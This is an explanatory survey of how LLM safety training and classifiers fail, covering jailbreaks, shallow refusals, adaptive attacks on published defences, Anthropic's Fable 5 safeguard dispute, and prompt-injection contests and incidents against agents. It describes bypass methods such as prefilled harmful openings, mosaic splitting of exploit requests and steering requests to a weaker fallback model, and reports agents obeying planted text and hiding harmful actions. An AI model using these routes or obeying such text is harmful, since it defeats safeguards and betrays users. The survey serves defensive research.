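*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023) reports attacks on models including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacks exploited gaps in what safety training covered and conflicts between safety and the models' other training objectives. The test set had 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming and 317 others. The attacks worked on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from red-teaming, even though the companies had used requests like these to improve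 their models. Any answer on the subject counted as a success, however poor, so the figure may overstate how much useful help an attacker would have got.

Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not solve either problem, because the objectives will still compete and a more capable model understands more forms of text that safety training may have missed. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model, which fits what Ball and colleagues later proved about weak prompt filters.

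Developers can fill a known gap by training on examples of it, and Anthropic now tests refusals in seven languages. Attackers can respond by combining techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence that a combination can get past a model's training even when the model resists each technique on its own. Competing objectives also persist. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than its predecessor to voice an extremist persona when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise.

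### Refusals a few tokens deep

Even when a model refuses, alignment training may have changed little beyond the first words of its answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied this in the pretrained and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, small open models from Meta and Google. On 330 harmful instructions, the aligned Llama model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when its answers were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model with no refusal training will usually continue a refusal once it has begun, so the training only has to supply the opening.

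To see whether developers' training takes this shortcut, the researchers fed both versions the same harmful answers and measured, at each position k,

KL( p(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ),

where p is the aligned model, q the pretrained one, x the request and y the harmful answer. The two models' predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, the aligned models went from almost never giving harmful content to doing so more than half the time.

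This helps explain why asking the model for an eager opening works. It may also explain why Nguyen and colleagues found harmful answers among 100 responses to an unchanged request, since sampling occasionally produces a first word that does not lead to a refusal.

Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example refusals refuse at once, and they wouldn't naturally start explaining a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the model soon learns to begin its answers to harmful requests with refusals, so it rarely goes on to write harmful text that could lose it reward. The researchers therefore trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which made several common attacks less effective.

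*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a later method that suppresses harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training between positions 20 and 100 of an answer, averaged over three models.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that greater depth is not enough. Language models tend to continue in the direction their text has already taken, so once a refusal has begun, its later tokens are already likely. Supervised training on a refusal pushes up each token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A first token with a probability of 0.1 therefore gets 90 times the push of a later token with a probability of 0.99. As a result, the training acts mostly on the opening, even when the example contains a long refusal.

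Their theorem assumes that the later tokens are almost certain. But in the real models they measured, they count probabilities around 0.5 as high, and a probability of 0.5 would still leave a push of 0.5. The theorem therefore better explains why training favours the opening than why the rest of the answer would stay unchanged.

The same tendency allows an attack in the middle of an answer. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. They tried this on three copies of Llama 2 7B Chat, each with different further training, and compared it with putting the harmful passage at the start. The table gives the share of harmful results for passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

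| Further training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Inside a refusal, 25 | Inside a refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovering from a harmful start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovering from harmful text at any point | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training a model to recover from a harmful start helped much less when the harmful text came later. Training with harmful text inserted at many points removed most of that difference, but a 100-token harmful passage at the start, twice as long as those used in training, still succeeded as an attack about a fifth of the time.

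An attacker can use this method only by writing part of the model's answer, which requires the model's weights or a service that lets users supply the start of a reply. The experiment matters more because it shows that the model learned to recover mainly in the situations it had practised. Training on insertions also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, cutting the success rate of the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack from 34.5% to 2.5% and that of PAIR from 7.5% to 1.0%. However, both are standard methods that nobody had designed to beat the new training.

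### Why fixed tests mislead

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that the automated text attacks then available were too weak to show whether an aligned model was robust. They broke models that also accepted images much more easily, by making small changes to the image. Later that year, Andy Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which could find text attacks that worked. It takes a lot of computation, using 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to produce a 20-token suffix. Attackers have since turned to language models that write and revise prompts in ordinary prose.

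Tests of defences did not keep up. Many researchers ran a fixed list of published attacks against their defence and reported that almost none worked. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, compared such static tests with adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or refines against the particular defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 defences of four kinds:

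- Prompting: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) and RPO, which adds text optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta's SecAlign.
- Filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secrets: Data Sentinel, which checks whether untrusted text stops a model from repeating a hidden key, and MELON, which runs the agent again with a dummy request and looks for the same tool calls.

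In every attack, the attacker proposed inputs, scored the results and used the best ones to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. The first used gradients, as Zou's attack does. The second trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning, giving it five rounds of feedback per session. In the third, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts while a second model scored them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

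Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were mainly defences against jailbreaks. On a standard set of harmful requests, the reinforcement-learning attacker beat RPO 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers 100%. One successful attack on RPO presented the request as research for a spy thriller, a clear example of competing objectives. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked on models with prompting defences and the kinds that worked on models without them.

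The other ten were defences against prompt injection, but they show the same difference between static and adaptive tests. StruQ failed in every case tested. SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks, and the search raised it to 96%. The table gives results for defences added to two ordinary models, first with one fixed attack template and then with the search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
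|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template never broke GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, while the search broke it in about half to four-fifths of cases. Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts, since the search could make up to 800 queries and needed only one to succeed. But in the cases where it succeeded, it took a median of between 38 and 110 queries, depending on the defence.

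Fixed tests mislead partly because developers often train on the same attacks or similar ones, so a low score may show only that the model has learned those examples. Many of the attacks also come from public lists that worked on older models. A real attacker can use other kinds of attack and drop any that the defence catches. Against MELON, the search reached a 76% success rate on one model when the attacker did not know how the defence worked. An attacker who did know soon found instructions that behaved differently in the second run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

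People did even better than the automated search. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both had attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every one. The best individual who tried them all succeeded in 75%. The success rate per submission was often very low, such as 0.2% against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching on one task, so a defence can block almost every submission and still be broken by someone.

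These results are strong evidence that attackers can adapt to a defence after its developer has finished it, but weaker evidence of how much effort that takes. Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They deliberately gave attackers plenty of computing power and, against the filters, let them see each filter's confidence score. Some of their figures suggest that training does make attacks take more effort. The search needed a median of 14 queries to beat an undefended 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 37 to beat Meta's SecAlign version.

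They also accept that training can produce real robustness if the developer searches for new attacks during training, as OpenAI did in IH-Challenge. This method has worked in image recognition, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search. As Anderson said of tiger teams, however, a defence is not proven secure because attackers failed to break it.

### Adding classifiers

Developers have responded by putting classifiers around their models. A classifier does not change the main model's parameters, so a conversation may still get the model to write malware, but the classifier can block the attempt.

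Anthropic's current design grew out of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. According to Anthropic, the version that protects Claude Fable 5.1 against cyber misuse first screens all traffic with a small probe that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The probe passes anything related to hacking to a second classifier, which is a language model. The system then uses both classifiers' outputs to decide whether to block the conversation.

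Anthropic trained these classifiers on forbidden exchanges, on variations that imitate likely jailbreaks, and on attacks from its automated red-teaming. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. When the classifiers block a request, most of Anthropic's products send it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model.

The provider's software runs the probe on every conversation, which meets one of Anderson's requirements, that the check is always invoked. The theorem by Ball and colleagues concerns filters whose builders cannot look inside the model, so it does not apply to the probe. But the probe is a learned filter, so the second premise applies to it as well as to alignment training, although the two are different defences.

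Adding a classifier to an alignment-trained model makes an attack harder. If the model wrongly helped with 10% of attacks, the classifier missed 1%, and the two failed independently, only 0.1% would get through. But a capable attacker looks for prompts that defeat both, so the failures are unlikely to be independent.

The malware case also requires a decision about what to block. In a post on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories:

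| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing or debugging malware, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, studying malware | Allow |

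A penetration test differs from a criminal break-in largely because the system's owner has permitted it, and the text of a request does not establish that permission. Anthropic therefore sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. This margin also limits what some jailbreaks achieve, because a prompt that shifts a classifier's threshold slightly may unlock only requests that Anthropic would have liked to allow.

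Because the classifiers leave a safety margin, they also flag some harmless requests. At the launch of Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of sessions ran without a switch to the older model, but false alarms fall more heavily on people who write or secure software. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's review of that model's system card, reports that the share of tasks on one benchmark that triggered the classifiers fell from 42% to 5% with Opus 5, with little change in measured resistance to attack. Better classifiers can thus reduce false alarms without letting more attacks through, at least in Anthropic's tests.

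### Claude Fable 5 and the export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

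Before the launch, outside participants in a bug bounty, which pays for reports of weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours testing those guardrails without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* also reports that the UK government's AI testing institute had made early progress towards one.

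Two days after the release, Amazon called Trump administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. About four and a half hours later, the White House sent a letter placing them under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

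The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, according to Fortune (2026). The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. A source familiar with the government's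 thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" for dismissing the finding as isolated instead of fixing the problem or pausing access.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Amazon had shown that someone could get an answer the classifiers should have blocked. Anthropic accepted that the method bypassed its safeguards, but said that it reached only the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Anthropic and the government could not agree on whether the same report showed that anything important had failed, whereas Microsoft can say fairly precisely when someone has breached the Windows kernel boundary.

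Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

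The 99% figure applies to one known technique, which Anthropic had trained a classifier to stop. It shows that a provider can repair a specific weakness in under three weeks, but not how well the classifier would do against an attacker who knows about the repair and changes the technique. Anthropic says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible", and it aims to find the serious ones before criminals do.

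After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes five levels, from 0 to 4, based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is level 0, regardless of its other scores. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

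Such a scale helps a government decide when to act, but it measures only the harm from one finding. A bypass that scores 0 because other models can do the same thing may still reveal a weakness that someone could exploit with a more dangerous request.

### Fable 5.1

By September, Anthropic had relaxed its restrictions. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, though the classifiers still block searches of compiled programs, where the user is more likely to be an attacker. If Amazon's researchers were working from source code, much of what they reported in June would now be permitted.

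The safety that training alone provides has not improved with every release. When Anthropic sent plainly harmful requests to its models without a system prompt or classifiers, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 94.67% of them, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 also did worse than the more recent Opus 5, mostly on questions about illegal drugs, where it would refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product, the figure for Fable 5.1 rose to 99.53%, and the model refused only 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

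These are single requests from people who are not trying to get around a refusal. Reviewers also read longer conversations in which a simulated user pushed towards harm. They noticed that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which helps an attacker who can keep the conversation going.

The full system, with classifiers, did much better under attack. Anthropic tested it with an adaptive automated attacker that can call the model up to 400 times per task. The attacker is told when the classifiers block it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A program checks whether the attacker has reached a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files and sending a signal to the attacker's server. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

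Outside testers also had little success. The firm 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. It also got the model to point out known vulnerabilities in code, which the rules now allow, but not to produce working exploits.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. Its testers never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational, such as a fix and a test to verify it. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the real objective, so the testers left it out. In four of these sessions, they got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

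This is the mosaic attack that Glukhov and colleagues described, carried out against one of the best-protected models available. Anthropic notes that the testers had to do much of the work by hand, and it expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to what an attacker could already do. The sessions still show that a classifier can enforce its policy on each request without detecting the purpose of the requests taken together.

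Adaptive attacks broke most defences published by 2025. But skilled testers who spent tens of hours attacking a model with several layers of protection, which its provider kept updating, mostly got fragments. Anthropic says it has found no jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. The record since 2023 therefore supports the fourth premise but doesn't show that every adaptive attacker succeeds.

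### Models without a provider

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that a provider's safeguards fail against attackers who run models with published weights. These attackers can run the model without the provider's classifier, and the developer has no effective way to update downloaded copies.

The only remaining defense is the model's own training, which the attacker can also change. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful instructions at the start and to 87.9% after six parameter updates.

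## The record of prompt injection against agents

An attacker trying to hijack someone else's agent cannot retrain it the way the owner of a downloaded model can. In the inbox case, the attacker controls only the text of an email. Developers now publish how often such planted text works against their agents, and these rates fell sharply during 2026. In the same year, researchers kept finding ways to hijack agents, and criminals began building tools to do it.

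### The Gray Swan contests

Many of the published figures come from contests that Gray Swan runs with the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which all had models in the contest, co-wrote the paper.

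Each scenario began with a conversation in which an agent was already working on a user's task. The conversation had one blank passage in a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a product review, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. The participant filled in the blank and saw how the agent responded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools for areas such as shopping and finance, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen.

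In one variation on the inbox case, the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The attack succeeds if the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline. The organisers chose harmful actions like this one because they resemble the agent's ordinary work.

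The attack also had to stay hidden. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final message concealed it. Users tend to read only that message, so they can still react to an attack that the agent mentions there.

Because of this second check, the published success rates are lower than the rates of hijacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the second check in about half of those, for a published rate of 8.5%, the highest in the contest. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest published rate, at 0.5%. Attackers hijacked it in about 2% of attempts, and it passed the second check in about a quarter of those.

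Participants found working attacks on every model. Their attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, so participants had not run out of working attacks when it ended.

More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak and could have been due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on how a developer trains its models than on how capable they are.

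Successful attacks often worked across many scenarios and models. One participant wrote a template to tell the agent that it was inside a simulation, and included a fake control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model to see how well they transferred. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who practises on a weak model may therefore learn little about beating a strong one, but an attack that beats a strong model can often be reused against others.

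Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That holds only if real attackers are no more skilled than the participants. OpenAI later tested GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack other models, on a copy of the contest. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

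### The September 2026 results

Gray Swan has kept running these contests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection, lists five more rounds between the first quarter of 2026 and August. Gray Swan also collects successful attacks into a benchmark so it can test a new model without organising another contest.

For the version that Anthropic reported in September, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked on many of the models in the contests. They cover 37 scenarios in which the agent might leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or make a payment. The table gives the success rates after 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

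| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer in Anthropic's comparison was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 8.5% for its new model on a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 27.0%.

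Resistance to prompt injection improved quickly within the year. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 less than a sixth as often as against Fable 5. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November.

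Gray Swan ran its attacks against Fable 5.1 7,124 times, and only five runs succeeded. A handful of better attacks could therefore change the model's scores considerably.

Fable 5.1 and the other models in the benchmark comparison face only attacks that people developed against different models. Anthropic now leaves out models that were targeted in the contests. It explains that these models usually do worse on the benchmark because participants fitted their attacks to them. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer, but the contest results suggest that the lack of targeted attacks matters a great deal for strong models, since attacks on weaker models seldom worked on them.

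An older model, which takes over when Anthropic's classifiers flag a request, also produced some of the answers in 23% of the benchmark runs and about half of the coding runs. This made little difference to the score, because attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that went to the older model and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special safeguards against injection. Anthropic understands that other developers' models were tested as the public uses them, possibly with extra safeguards, and OpenAI says its safeguards were on for GPT-6 Astra. This difference probably makes Anthropic's lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic decides which results to publish, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol falls within the range Anthropic gave for most other models.

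### Coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, to test what happens when an attacker keeps searching, which a fixed set of attacks cannot show. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. In the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 tasks against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones, with 200 attempts at each task. Gray Swan has also built a stronger version for coding, trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

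To test browsing, Anthropic used attacks that professional testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and made ten attempts in each of 110 settings. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models could reason before acting, and none had Anthropic's safeguards against prompt injection.

| Model | Coding, first Shade | Coding, stronger Shade | Computer use | Browsing |
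|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 2.64% (10 of 110) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 2.09% (7 of 110) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 2.50% (6 of 14) | 6.04% (18 of 110) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.28% (2 of 110) |

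In February 2026, Anthropic reported that a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use worked 17.8% of the time, and that within 200 attempts the attacker succeeded on 78.6% of tasks. By September, the success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 was about 250 times lower, and the attacker succeeded on 14% of tasks. The comparison is not exact, because an older model answered 10% of Fable 5.1's requests in the September test, but that share is too small to explain the improvement.

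The coding results are much worse. The stronger version of Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in more than half of its individual attempts, whereas the success rate on Gray Swan's fixed coding benchmark was only 0.3% even after 15 attempts. Anthropic thinks this version of Shade has a far greater advantage than a real attacker would, because Gray Swan optimised it on the same 40 tasks it was tested on. Anthropic still plans to make it the main coding test.

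Most of the successful coding attacks did not reach Fable 5.1. The injected instructions often triggered the hacking classifier, a safeguard against users who want malware, which then sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a model that was easier to hijack. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came from one of them. That implies Opus 4.8 obeyed the injected instructions in roughly nine out of ten of the requests it received. An attacker who knew this might include text about hacking to get requests sent to Opus 4.8.

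None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and nobody knows how Fable 5.1 would have handled those. Gray Swan had also trained the attacker on older models, so it had not learned Fable 5.1's particular weaknesses.

Claude Sonnet 5 gives a cleaner comparison, because none of its requests in the first coding test went to another model. The first version of Shade succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against it and the stronger version in 19.47%. The model was the same, so the difference came from the attacker, which means a success rate describes a particular pairing of model and attacker.

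Anthropic can reduce these rates with probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded on 36 of the 40 tasks. In browsing, Anthropic combined the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and none of the attacks on Fable 5.1 worked. But the browsing attacks came from a fixed collection, so the attacker could not revise them after being blocked.

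The kind of work in which agents best resist prompt injection varies from test to test. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attacks succeeded 2.51% of the time against coding agents, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 4.82% for agents with other tools. They suggest that their coding scenarios, which came from real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training more closely. On the September benchmark, Fable 5.1 did worst in computer use, where 4.1% of attacks got through within 15 attempts, and best with other tools, where none did. On Shade, coding was far more vulnerable than computer use.

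Reasoning before acting seems to help in some cases. In computer use, Shade succeeded in 0.18% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 when the model reasoned first and 3.57% when it did not. But against the first coding attacker, Sonnet 5 did slightly better without reasoning. Gray Swan discovered that in previous tests of Claude 5 models, the runs labelled "without thinking" had reasoning switched on, so earlier comparisons of this kind are unreliable.

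### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI reports direct injection, where the user is the attacker, separately from indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, and 3.77% of its indirect attacks. In September, OpenAI reported rates of 0.01% for direct and 0.21% for indirect attacks on GPT-6 Astra.

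Indirect attacks may work more often because an agent has to use the content that carries them. It can refuse a user who demands the system prompt, but it has to read an email to summarise it. For an agent that handles an inbox, the relevant figure is therefore the success rate of indirect attacks, and a single overall rate for "prompt injection" could be misleading.

OpenAI also trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so these low rates may partly reflect familiarity with the attacker. Gray Swan's attacks provide an external check. If each attack independently had a 0.21% chance of working, about 3% of 15-attempt series would include a success. The actual figure for GPT-6 Astra was 8.5%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that the internal test is easier than the external one.

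Another OpenAI test shows that a model can resist familiar injections and still obey planted text in a new setting. An agent doing a browsing task comes across a message board where posts encourage it to disclose private information or approve unauthorised access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs, although it had resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. GPT-6 Astra never followed them. Both models found the board in almost every run, but GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in only 27% of runs, compared with 84% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% does not estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

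Researchers outside the large developers have also found high rates of successful attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models with 56 kinds of attack on 40 long tasks, in 41,824 runs. A substantial fraction of the attacks worked, and more capable models were not consistently more robust. Classifiers built to moderate chat conversations did poorly at detecting instructions hidden in an agent's environment. Adding warnings to the agent's instructions helped more than any other single defence tested, but its effect on ordinary tasks varied between models.

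### Attacks on real products

EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, closely resembled the inbox case. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. A single email could lead Copilot to put private information in the address of an image. The victim's software then loaded the image automatically and sent the information out with the request, without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

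For the attack to work, the model had to follow the attacker's instructions, and the software around it had to load an image from an address that contained private data. A benchmark that only checks whether the agent makes a particular tool call could miss this attack.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Another poisoned an agent's memory, the notes that some agents keep between sessions. If an attacker plants an instruction there, the agent may read it again during a later task, long after the user has closed the web page it came from. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe could not measure such delayed effects because each agent had only one turn to respond.

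Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were also developing tools to hijack agents through outside content. The report is evidence of intent and investment, but it does not show how often the tools work. The phishing emails that Barracuda found have the same limitation, since a message written to manipulate an assistant may fail.

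Planted instructions can come from legitimate companies too. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Alibaba's cloud business had been sending agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company used the prompts as part of its anti-abuse measures and said it would stop sending them. An agent might find such a request harder to recognise as an attack than a stranger's, because it comes from a service the user chose.

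### Why low rates and working attacks coexist

Reports of successful attacks usually leave out the failures. A research team may try hundreds of messages before finding one that hijacks an agent, and publish only that one. Four successful teams in ten days are therefore compatible with a success rate well below 1% per attempt. The reports prove that attacks can succeed, but not how often, because nobody knows how many attempts there were.

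The lowest attack success rates also belong to a few of the newest models. On the September benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against most other developers' models between 24% and 53% of the time. Companies may keep older or cheaper models in their products for months, and an attacker can look for those. Fable 5.1's results in coding show that even a user who chooses a robust model may rely on a weaker one for part of the work.

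In other respects, tests make agents look more vulnerable than they are in use. Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, describes a public challenge in which people tried to get an email agent to reveal a secret. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had short rules against revealing credentials or running code because of anything in an email. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had obtained the secret.

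Shade had hijacked the same model in 17.8% of single attempts at computer use. The tasks were different, and the challenge protected one clearly defined secret with explicit rules, while Shade could optimise its attacks on the tasks in the test. A real attacker probably falls between the two.

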